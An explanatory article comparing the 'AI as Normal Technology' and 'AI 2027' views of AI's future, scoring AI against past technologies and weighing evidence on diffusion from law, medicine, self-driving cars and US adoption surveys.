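# AI as normal technology or as transformative AI: how each view scores AI against past technologies

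## What are the two views, and what is an attribute coding?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do work for which people normally use their own intelligence. Its best-known products today are large language models, which can answer questions, draft documents and write software after training on vast amounts of text. People who study AI disagree about what sort of change it will bring. Those who hold the normal-technology view expect it to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did, with people in charge. Those who hold the transformative-AI view, which comes in several versions, expect AI to take over the research that produces better AI and then to change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, probably soon.

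Most people now cite one text for each view, and both texts appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April, sets out a story, with dates, of how AI might overtake people. About two weeks later, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both then at Princeton University. The timing was a coincidence, but people still pair the two texts. The columnist Ezra Klein, for example, has used them to represent the sides of the debate, as Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* notes.

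### AI 2027 and the transformative-AI view

Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster who topped the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. They wrote the content of *AI 2027* with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it as a story. Their main prediction is that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution did.

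The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that wants its models above all to help with AI research. By early 2026, this help lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. The January 2027 model triples the pace. During that year, the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming every human at every task. The authors call this speed roughly their median guess and think progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. The story then splits into two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown".

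The title makes the forecast look more definite than it was. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year (the mode). Their medians, the years by which each thought the event as likely as not to have happened, were later because their forecasts had a long tail of late dates. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that the scenario's timeline was close to what Kokotajlo's own median had been when the group began writing.

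People use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for very different things, so the event in question needs a definition. Later in 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen wrote a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It uses "strong AGI" for AI systems that learn, adapt, generalise to new situations, operate on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had median dates for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031 respectively. By the time of the joint statement, these had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033.

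Other versions of the view are less tied to a date. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition depends only on AI's effect, so it doesn't require a machine that beats people at everything. Ajeya Cotra, his colleague there, put her median for transformative AI at about 2050 in a 2020 report, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. If 2027 passed without dramatic change, that would count against one dated scenario but wouldn't refute the broader view, which is therefore harder to test.

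### AI as Normal Technology

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor present their thesis as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe current AI as a tool and think that treating it as a humanlike intelligence is neither accurate nor useful. They predict that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades. They recommend that people keep treating it as a tool and stay in control of it, which they think requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

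The word "normal" has misled many readers. It covers electricity and the internet, which are general-purpose technologies, meaning that most of the economy comes to use them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions. A technology can reorganise factories and offices and still be normal in this sense. Narayanan and Kapoor reject treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent (far more capable than any human). In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they conceded that "AI as Technology" would in an ideal world have been the better title. They say in the joint statement that AI could in the long run automate most cognitive tasks, as the industrial revolution did most physical ones, so they are not forecasting stagnation.

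Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades because they think benefits and harms arrive when people put AI to use, several steps after a laboratory has invented something. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside comparison of the two texts by Second Thoughts, says they differ on where progress happens. In *AI 2027*, a research lab develops superintelligence in relative isolation, whereas for Narayanan and Kapoor progress depends on a back-and-forth between research and real-world use. They have kept this view as the models improved. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide knowledge work into deciding, executing and delivering. They argue that AI compresses execution, but that better models alone will not remove the human work of deciding and delivering.

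Narayanan and Kapoor give no probabilities and no end date. Their essay describes what they take to be the median outcome, excludes military AI, and stops at a world in which AI is far more advanced than today's. They say they do not know what comes after that, much as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have usefully predicted computers. Scott Alexander complained about this in his reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Since they gave no date, he guessed one from their analogy, in which industrialisation and electrification were some 50 to 100 years apart. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in the AI as Normal Technology guide that dated scenarios only make sense within the other side's worldview. When asked what 2027 would look like, they said it would look pretty much like 2025.

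When Narayanan and Kapoor published the guide, they planned to finish a book in late 2026 for publication in 2027. In spring 2026, they still said in *AI as Normal Technology* that they would expand the essay into their next book. Meanwhile, they have developed the argument in follow-up essays, including one on why AI will not automatically make legal services cheaper.

### Reference classes and attribute coding

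Both texts make claims about a technology whose main effects lie in the future, so the reader has to decide which past cases are a fair guide. Forecasters call these cases a reference class. For example, a car insurer has never seen a particular 19-year-old drive, so it bases the premium on how often similar drivers have crashed.

It is difficult to decide which past customers count as similar to a new one. The same customer belongs to the groups of all drivers, teenage drivers and people who drive small old cars in the countryside, and each group has its own accident rate. Attribute coding makes this choice explicit. The insurer lists the properties it believes matter, such as age, engine size, yearly mileage and district, then scores the new customer and past customers on each and looks for the past customers whose scores are closest. Two insurers who disagree about one score, such as whether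 a hatchback with a tuned engine counts as a sports car, may pick different past drivers and quote different premiums from identical records.

The same procedure applies to AI, with technologies in place of drivers. Someone who scores AI much like electricity has reason to expect it to follow electricity's slow timetable. Someone who scores it unlike any earlier machine will look for a precedent elsewhere or conclude that none exists.

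Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use car insurance as an illustration, in a passage on risk that the AI Futures Project reply quotes. They say a sound probability can come from a reference class, as with car accidents, or from a precise model, as in poker, and that neither exists for AI risk. Yet on the economy they rely throughout on a reference class of electricity, computers and the internet. I see no contradiction in this if we keep the two questions apart, since history holds many cases of technologies spreading and none of an AI catastrophe. It does mean that comparisons with past technologies are better supported on speed than on danger. *AI 2027* also expresses doubts about precedent. It likens its task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, and calls its own task "an even larger departure from past case studies".

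### How each side scores AI

Neither side has published numerical scores for AI, so the scores below are in words and reconstructed from each side's arguments. Those for the transformative-AI view follow the *AI 2027* team, which has answered Narayanan and Kapoor most directly.

| Attribute | Normal-technology view | Transformative-AI view |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of diffusion: how hard it is for people and organisations to take AI up and adapt their work to it | High; decades, as with earlier general-purpose technologies | Low for the users who matter most, above all the AI companies |
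| Autonomy: how long and how independently AI acts without a person directing or checking it | Limited, and people can and should keep it so | Limited before strong AGI, very high after it |
| Generality: how wide a range of tasks one system can do without being rebuilt for each | Rising in steps; consequential uses still need separate development | Already high, and heading for nearly everything people can do |
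| Room above human performance | Small in most real-world cognitive tasks, large in a few such as chess | Large; no reason to expect a ceiling near the best humans |
| Self-improvement: whether AI can speed up its own development | Gradual, and unable to remove limits outside the laboratory | Likely to become a fast loop, within 2 to 10 years as of 2025 |

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay ties the speed of AI's diffusion to how fast people, firms and institutions can change their habits. Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor have looked only at the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals and courts, and that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. The users that matter in his scenario are the AI companies, the government and the military.

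The autonomy scores are based on opposite expectations about how much control people will delegate to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI, partly because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth buying. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers start managing teams of AI systems, which then surpass them.

The two views differ less on generality than the table may suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that each advance in AI methods widens the range of tasks a computer can do for a given effort, and that language models have made a translation app almost trivial to build. They deny that this carries over to work where errors have serious consequences and simulation is hard, as in driving. Alexander argues in the AI Futures Project reply that AI is already so general, and in some ways so similar to a person, that fitting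 it into a job takes almost no effort. For example, a lawyer can consult it as she would a paralegal.

Narayanan and Kapoor give two examples of tasks at which they predict AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people: forecasting events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interest. Chance limits what any forecaster can achieve, and they believe that good human teams are already near the limit. Alexander accepts that there is a limit but sees no reason why it should be at the human level.

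The two sides differ most over how much the score for self-improvement matters. Alexander calls self-improvement the biggest disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as almost a side issue, because they think AI that redesigns itself would still face outside bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems. But they add, in a footnote to the AI as Normal Technology guide, that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster.

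### What the reconstruction gains and what it may distort

Breaking the views into attributes makes room for people who agree with part of each. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's account of slow effects on jobs but calls AI "abnormal" when it comes to risk, as they recounted in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026. The coding shows how he can hold both positions. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything, so diffusion could be hard for a hospital but easy for a criminal, a difference that a single score for diffusion hides.

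Narayanan and Kapoor would still object to this exercise. They write in the AI as Normal Technology guide that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and that they are not sorting technologies into "normal" and "abnormal". The core of their view is a causal account of how a new capability comes to affect society. They also regard each worldview as a set of assumptions, vocabulary and readings of the evidence that support one another, and they warn that mixing the two may produce an inconsistent hodgepodge. This is somewhat in tension with their statement, in the same guide, that a reader can coherently accept their economic argument without their safety argument. The two remarks are consistent if the reader first grants what both arguments assume, notably that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible. A table of separate attributes does not show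 that shared assumption.

The autonomy score is the least like a measurement. An insurer's entry for engine size records a fact about the car, but when Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool under human control, they are partly saying what companies and governments ought to do. If companies and governments did otherwise, the score would change even if the technology didn't.

In the Asterisk statement, the *AI 2027* team agrees that AI is, broadly speaking, a normal technology until strong AGI, so several of their scores describe systems that they expect but nobody has yet built. The scores also depend on each other. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI systems become more autonomous, more general and better than any human because AI has first sped up AI research. Treating the five attributes as independent would hide how much the transformative-AI view depends on self-improvement.

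## Why do the two sides disagree about how fast AI can spread?

Narayanan and Kapoor base their score for the difficulty of diffusion on a model of how an invention changes an economy. The model has four stages, and they argue that something slows each one. Alexander accepts that some users will be slow to adopt AI, but he doubts that those users matter much.

### The four stages and their speed limits

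In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, the development of new AI methods, from innovation, the development of products that use them. They divide diffusion, which follows, into early adoption and adaptation. During early adoption, individuals start to use a product and learn to use it well. During adaptation, organisations, laws and norms change around it, which often requires many people to act together.

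Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give each stage an example and a metric. They also list eight speed limits in a row, apparently two for each stage.

| Stage | Example | Metric | Speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding; the "last mile" problem |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Uplift studies | Gap between capability and reliability; dependence on diffusion |
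| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisational change; laws and norms |

Researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, a habit called herding. For example, AI researchers spent decades neglecting neural networks, which all of today's language models run on. Benchmarks, which are standard tests, can show that a method has improved without showing that anyone can use it. To test whether people can, Narayanan and Kapoor want uplift studies, in which professionals try a tool in realistic conditions and researchers measure how much it helps. They say these studies usually find a modest benefit.

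The gap between capability and reliability is easiest to see in agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. An agent that can book a trip may still get too many bookings wrong for anyone to sell it. Developers find many of these errors only once people use the product, so innovation has to wait for diffusion. Narayanan says in his slides that AI has finished learning from the internet and now needs to learn by doing. Much of what it needs to learn is unwritten knowledge held by a firm's staff, and the firm may not want to share its data, so developers may have to repeat the process sector by sector or even firm by firm.

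A company can now release a new capability to millions of people on the day it is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor call this deployment, which they distinguish from diffusion. In the AI as Normal Technology guide, they write that people who came to the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while they waited for computers to become affordable. They accept that the loss of this wait has probably made diffusion slightly faster. But people still have to change their habits and learn what can go wrong, and institutions change even more slowly. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories, and air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century.

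Most of these limits lie outside the AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, similarly says that buying more Nvidia chips can't speed up the later stages. But the argument assumes that AI won't do much of the work of those stages itself. Steve Newman, who wrote the Second Thoughts comparison, suspects that believers in short timelines would dispute this assumption. Firms had to restructure jobs to suit earlier technologies, but a flexible enough AI might adapt to the job.

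### Legal services through the four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor, with Harvard law student Justin Curl, have applied their framework in detail to the legal profession. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) sorts the obstacles into three bottlenecks: regulation, the adversarial nature of American law, and the need for human involvement. The paper's cases also fit the four stages.

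At the invention stage, GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is very weak evidence of how well it could practise law, because the exam rewards memorised knowledge, which is what language models are best at. To turn the model into a product, a developer has to decide which legal work to attempt. It is fairly easy to check whether software has sorted requests by area of law correctly, but harder to check a brief, which has no single right answer and may cite cases the model invented. Curl and colleagues report that better models have not yet led to more reliable legal products.

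Early adoption should be easiest where the need is greatest and the task is simple, as in debt collection lawsuits. More than 70% of people sued by debt collectors in the United States lose because they never respond, although many of the suits have no merit. New York offers a tick-box form for responding, but defendants must decide whether to invoke "laches", a defence based on the other side's unreasonable delay. A nonprofit, Upsolve, trained volunteers to help people fill in the form and asked the courts to protect it from New York's ban on practising law without a licence. A federal judge granted that protection, but an appeals court threw out the ruling. A chatbot could give much the same help as the volunteers, but whoever offered it might run the same legal risk. LegalZoom, which automates legal paperwork, has faced lawsuits in several states accusing it of practising law without a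 licence, most recently in 2024.

If the law allows all this and both sides of a lawsuit have excellent AI, each side does more work, because the result often depends on whose work is better. Something similar may have happened when documents became digital. Before a trial, each party has to search its records and hand over what the other side is entitled to see. Digital search made this cheaper per document, but there were far more documents, and lawyers could raise an opponent's costs by requesting too much or by hiding useful pages among irrelevant ones. Among Fortune 200 companies, average litigation costs in larger cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues admit that the evidence is too thin to say how much of this increase was due to digitisation. If AI did make legal work almost free, they expect the next delay to come from judges,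 who would still need time to decide each case. They cite a rough estimate that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold.

Other legal scholars also expect more legal work. *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox* (Chang, 2026) applies an observation from 1865 that people who use a resource more efficiently end up consuming more of it. Chang thinks efficiency will lower the effective cost of legal services and so expand the work. Curl and colleagues, however, doubt that clients will get the outcomes they want for less money. More work for lawyers would fit both accounts, so it wouldn't be evidence for one over the other.

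The example of law supports the claim that AI's benefits will be limited better than the claim that AI will spread slowly. Every law firm in the country could use AI by next year, but clients would be no better off if both sides in each lawsuit simply wrote more. The regulations that limit AI's spread in law can also change. Arizona and Utah both relaxed their rules on who may own and run a legal business. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of businesses authorised under the new rules grew from 19 to 136 in Arizona, but fell from 39 to 11 in Utah, where the state supreme court raised its requirements again. The two states diverged this much in only three years, for reasons unrelated to AI.

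### The evidence from prediction tools

Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on their own earlier research to show that diffusion is slow where errors can do serious harm. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to a person so that an institution can make a decision about them, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime or whether a child is at risk of maltreatment. Most of these tools run on statistical techniques that are decades old, usually a regression on a small set of hand-picked facts. More complex machine learning is rare, and none of the tools uses transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that diffusion in these areas lags decades behind innovation. They think a major reason is safety, since it's harder to anticipate how a complex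 model will behave in every situation.

The list is good evidence that old methods persist, but caution is only one possible explanation. An agency has no reason to replace a regression with a complicated model that predicts people's futures no better. Wang and colleagues also wanted to show that institutions should treat such tools as illegitimate unless the developer can justify them, partly because the tools had already spread so widely. They weren't trying to measure a time lag.

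Narayanan and Kapoor's most detailed case is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which supplies patient records software to many American hospitals, built the tool and found it accurate in its own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One cause was that the training data mistakenly included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the model was partly "predicting" what a doctor had already noticed.

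A later study, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, cites earlier findings that the tool caught 33% of cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other studies scored how well the tool ranked patients by risk at between 0.47 and 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports scores between 0.82 and 0.92 for this version, based on 227,091 hospital stays in four large health systems. It still produced many false alerts, and its performance varied so much between institutions that the paper advises each one to run its own tests. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organisations often have to learn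 separately.

In other ways the case fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument badly. They blame the failure on the hidden errors of complex models, but the first version was a penalised logistic regression, a close relative of the older statistical methods on their list. Hundreds of hospitals have installed the second version, and health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them locally first. The case shows that a tool that does well in its developer's tests may do worse on the ward, but not that worries about safety slow adoption. If anything, it suggests that hospitals are less cautious than Narayanan and Kapoor think.

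A broader forecast by the New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, has the same gap. The institute predicts that the difficulty of using machine learning in safety-critical work will keep sharply limiting the technology's productive impact. That follows if buyers reject unreliable tools, but some plainly don't.

### Bold adopters and key actors

In the AI Futures Project reply, Alexander argues that these prediction tools are a relic of the 2010s. A hospital that wanted one had to hold long meetings, pay the developer millions, hire specialists to connect it to the hospital's systems and send doctors on training courses. A doctor can start using a chatbot without any of this. Alexander, himself a doctor, says he and a growing number of his colleagues type in a treatment plan and ask the AI to check for red flags. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.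 Lawyers use chatbots too, and some have been caught citing cases that don't exist.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that figures like these combine very different uses. One survey that found most doctors using AI counted the transcription of dictated notes. They regard asking AI for a second opinion as a more serious use but still a sensible one, because even an unreliable tool can help catch mistakes. In terms of the four stages, Alexander has shown that early adoption can happen without an institution's permission, but he hasn't shown that adaptation can. A doctor may consult a chatbot about every patient while the hospital employs the same staff and runs its wards as before.

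Alexander's larger claim is that the boldest adopters will determine how fast AI spreads. His example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update in 2025. The company briefly took it offline, and people kept using it after it returned. This shows that some companies will release a product without testing it properly and that many users will forgive them. But such companies will set the pace for everyone else only if their boldness is also profitable, so that cautious competitors must copy them or lose business.

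Companies sometimes gain by ignoring the rules. Newman gives the example of Uber, which ignored taxi laws, and Curl and colleagues make the same point about Uber and Airbnb. Both companies accepted fines and grew so quickly that lawmakers had little choice but to legalise what they were doing. The example is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who co-wrote the paper with Curl. Litigation might go the same way, since a firm whose opponents use AI to produce more work will feel pressure to use it too. But a hospital that injures patients with an untested system can expect lawsuits, and other hospitals have little reason to imitate it.

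The case in *AI 2027*, though, rests mostly on the AI laboratories, the government and the military, so it doesn't depend on the hospital. Alexander's evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

His case is strongest for the laboratories. They face little regulation, they know how to use AI, and nothing in particular stops them from using a new model for AI research as soon as they have it. On government, he cites a survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. He also points to reports that the Trump administration may have based its 2025 tariffs on a chatbot's advice, since popular chatbots suggested a similar formula when people asked. The administration denied it. If the reports were right, a single chatbot session affected world trade, and measuring hours spent using AI would not have captured that effect. For the military,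 he cites contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025, more than a year before the equivalent event in the scenario. The contracts show that the department intends to use AI, but by Narayanan and Kapoor's standard they don't yet amount to even early adoption.

Alexander concedes that AI will spread more slowly in industry, especially where it needs robots and rebuilt factories. He thinks these barriers can be overcome, partly because AI would help.

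### Self-driving cars and teenage drivers

Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of the outside world slowing innovation. They compare the cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improve in a loop. A better car can drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which engineers use to improve it. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing itself. The loop for self-driving cars took more than two decades, because safety limited how much each round of driving could expand on the last.

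In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Narayanan, Cotra pointed out that the example contains two delays. Developers have to wait for real-world data, and people may be reluctant to be test subjects while the system still has bugs. Some of those bugs are hard to imagine in advance, such as one Newman describes, in which Waymo's self-driving cars crowded into a parking lot at night and kept honking at each other.

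Alexander argues that self-driving cars were slow to develop because AI has poor data efficiency, meaning that it needs far more examples than a person does to learn the same thing. Teenagers learn to drive within months without practising regularly, and some drive tolerably after 10 to 20 hours, so the task itself can't require two decades of practice. He expects data efficiency to improve as AI gets more computing power and better algorithms and contributes more to its own development. He also sees no reason why improvement should stop at the human level, especially since people differ so much in how quickly they learn.

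The example of the teenager does show that learning to drive doesn't inherently take two decades. But the comparison is a little unfair, because a teenager starts lessons with sixteen years' experience of judging distances and guessing what other people are about to do. Alexander's argument depends on the prediction that an AI could acquire something similar from its other training.

Even if software learns to drive safely, its operator still has to prove that it does. Suppose that human drivers cause a serious crash once every million miles on average, and that crashes happen at random. A fleet of cars exactly as dangerous as that would still have about a 5% chance (e⁻³, or 0.0498) of covering three million miles without a serious crash. An operator who wants to be 95% confident that its cars are safer than human drivers therefore needs them to drive about three million miles without a serious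 crash, however quickly the software learned. We don't ask this of teenagers, partly because we have long experience of human drivers and partly because a bad teenage driver has only one car, while a mistake in a fleet's software is in every vehicle.

Better data efficiency would therefore shorten Cotra's first delay a good deal and her second much less. Simulators could replace some of the test miles if regulators trusted them. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that developers will still need slow experiments in most work where errors matter, and they extend the argument from cars to drug testing and economic policy. Alexander answers that people learn about society largely by reading history and talking to each other, and that ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day to learn from. That may well be enough to make an AI good at social science, but it wouldn't shorten a drug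 trial that has to follow patients for five years.

AI may improve at writing software more as AlphaZero improved at games than as self-driving cars have improved, because a program can often be run and checked within minutes, without the risks of testing a car on the road. Newman notes that some people also expect an AI that becomes extremely good at coding to carry general skills over to other work, where it would then need less real-world feedback. If they are right, driving is a poor guide even to some of the fields that resemble it.

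### Two scores for one attribute

Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides score different things. Narayanan and Kapoor score how hard it is for AI to spread through the whole economy, including the parts that have to reorganise before they benefit, while Alexander scores how hard it is for a few decisive actors to adopt it. Both scores would be correct if an AI laboratory started using a new model this afternoon and a court system took thirty years to adopt it.

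The two scores are harder to apply to some of Alexander's actors than to others. "The government" includes both a political adviser, who can easily ask a chatbot about tariffs, and air traffic control, which can't adopt AI so casually. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay excludes the military, so they have made no forecast about it for Alexander to refute.

They do disagree about what happens next. Alexander thinks laboratories that had built superintelligence could use it to remove the obstacles that slow everyone else, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor think the obstacles would remain. Quick adoption inside a laboratory therefore casts doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI will take decades to spread only if it produces an AI capable enough to change how courts, hospitals and regulators work, and that depends on whether AI can speed up its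 own development.

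## What do adoption figures show about the speed of diffusion?

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, reached a mass market when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists now have almost four years of data on its spread, but the two sides disagree about what the data show. Alexander writes in the AI Futures Project reply that AI appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the AI as Normal Technology guide, "completely disagree" that people are adopting it at an unprecedented speed. The two sides disagree partly because researchers can measure adoption by the number of people with access to a chatbot, the number who use it, the hours they spend on it, the money they pay for it, or the work they produce with it. These measures have grown at very different rates.

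### The survey that both sides quote

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024. From workers' reports of how often and for how long they used it, the paper also estimated that it assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of all US work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cite both findings in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay and stress how few hours that is. Alexander replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. He also expects the hours to rise quickly.

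Bick and colleagues collected 5,014 responses from an online panel and weighted them to match the US government's monthly labour survey. Because people who fill in online surveys may be keener on technology than everyone else, the economists compared their later results with a Pew Research Center survey that sampled postal addresses and included people without internet access. In Pew's survey, 27% of adults under 65 said in February 2024 that they had used ChatGPT, compared with 29% in the economists' surveys later that year. Their estimate of the share of users is therefore probably about right, but their estimate of hours is much rougher because respondents chose from broad brackets of time.

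Bick and colleagues estimated AI's effect on output by assuming that it makes a person 25% more productive at a task, the median result of five randomised studies. Multiplying 25% by the share of work hours that involve AI, 0.5% to 3.5%, gives a rise in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. They advise caution because results from small trials may not hold across an economy.

Bick and colleagues modelled their questions on those the government asked about computers in 1984, so the two technologies can be compared. Two years after ChatGPT's release, 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Three years after IBM released its personal computer (PC), 25% of workers used a computer for theirs. The gap was far larger outside work, at 34% for AI and 5% for PCs. Most of AI's lead therefore came from private use, where price matters a lot, and ChatGPT has a free version.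 Narayanan and Kapoor raise the same objection about price, and add that the comparison ignores how many hours people spent on each technology. The starting dates are also debatable. Bick and colleagues chose them partly by asking ChatGPT. They counted PC adoption from 1981, although three popular home computers went on sale in 1977, and an earlier start would make PC adoption look even slower.

The economists have repeated the survey every quarter. The table combines Bick, Blandin and Deming's series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, with figures from *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog.

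| Measure (United States, ages 18 to 64) | Around the third quarter of 2024 | Around the second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI for any purpose | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Employed adults who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours that it assists | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours that it saves, by workers' own estimates | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The 2024 figures are higher than those the two sides quote because Bick and colleagues have since revised their estimates upwards. Comparing the original 39.4% with today's 61.8% would therefore exaggerate the growth. The revised share of work hours assisted by AI in 2024, 6.3%, is also above the range Narayanan and Kapoor cite, though it is still a small part of the working week.

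A much larger share of people now use AI than used earlier technologies at the same stage. AI use passed 60% about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, whereas the internet took seven years to reach that share and PCs had reached only 70% after 22 years. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* gives a lower figure, from Pew. Pew's 2024 survey included people over 65, who used ChatGPT very little, and a similar difference in age range may explain part of the gap.

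The table suggests that most of the growth in AI-assisted hours came from new users. If weekly users work average hours, AI assisted about 15% of each user's hours in 2024 and 16% in 2026. Each assisted hour saved workers a little over 20 minutes in both years, which is surprising given how much the models improved in between. But the survey question may miss some of the improvement. According to Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the highest answer a worker can give is "more than 4 additional hours" a week, so someone who saves five hours and someone who saves thirty give the same answer.

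### The race to 100 million users

People who think AI is spreading at record speed often share a chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Instagram, Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the choice of comparison apps. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter are of little use until your friends have joined, so they grow slowly at first. Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix started with a limited catalogue and charged a subscription. Pokémon Go and Threads grew as fast as ChatGPT or faster, and Threads turned out to be "something of a dud".

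Their more important objection is that growth slowed after those two months. Many early users were curious people who had heard the buzz, and a year later ChatGPT had apparently grown only from 100 million to 200 million users. They are right that growth slowed, but it didn't stop. Bick and colleagues note that ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users by December 2024, according to OpenAI. If these counts are comparable, it was still adding about 100 million users a year.

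Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the chart mainly shows deployment, because two months is too short for people to change how they work. As an example of the difference, they cite reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered these models, fewer than 1% of users were using one on any given day.

This figure doesn't separate paying subscribers from people on the free plan, who had much less access to these models, so part of the gap may have been a gap in deployment. But OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, chose between models automatically, and Narayanan and Kapoor say this increased the use of reasoning dramatically. Many of the millions of people who had not adopted a better tool for almost a year then did so without having to learn anything, because OpenAI had changed a default. Some of the learning curves that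 slow diffusion are evidently product design problems, which a developer can fix quickly.

Medicine supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. In the American Medical Association's survey, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. Alexander quotes a figure of 76% for doctors who had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, so measured adoption depends heavily on which use the question asks about.

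### Wide but shallow use at work

The most detailed evidence on what workers do with AI comes from the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), which surveyed nearly 14,000 workers. Each worker saw the ten most important tasks in their occupation and reported which ones they performed and which of those AI regularly helped with. The paper calls adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks had a majority of workers using it, and no task had more than 70%.

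Two people who do nearly the same work often differ in whether they use AI for it. Age, education and sex explain little of this difference, but experience seems to matter, since people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about learning curves, because both workers have access to the same models. It also gives a reason to expect people to use AI for more of their tasks as more of them reach six months of experience.

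Rules and the consequences of errors also seem to affect adoption. Based on a common method of predicting how far AI could affect each job, 61% of medical secretaries would be expected to use AI, but only 16.8% do. The same pattern reportedly appears in other work with sensitive records. By contrast, 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, about twice what such methods predict.

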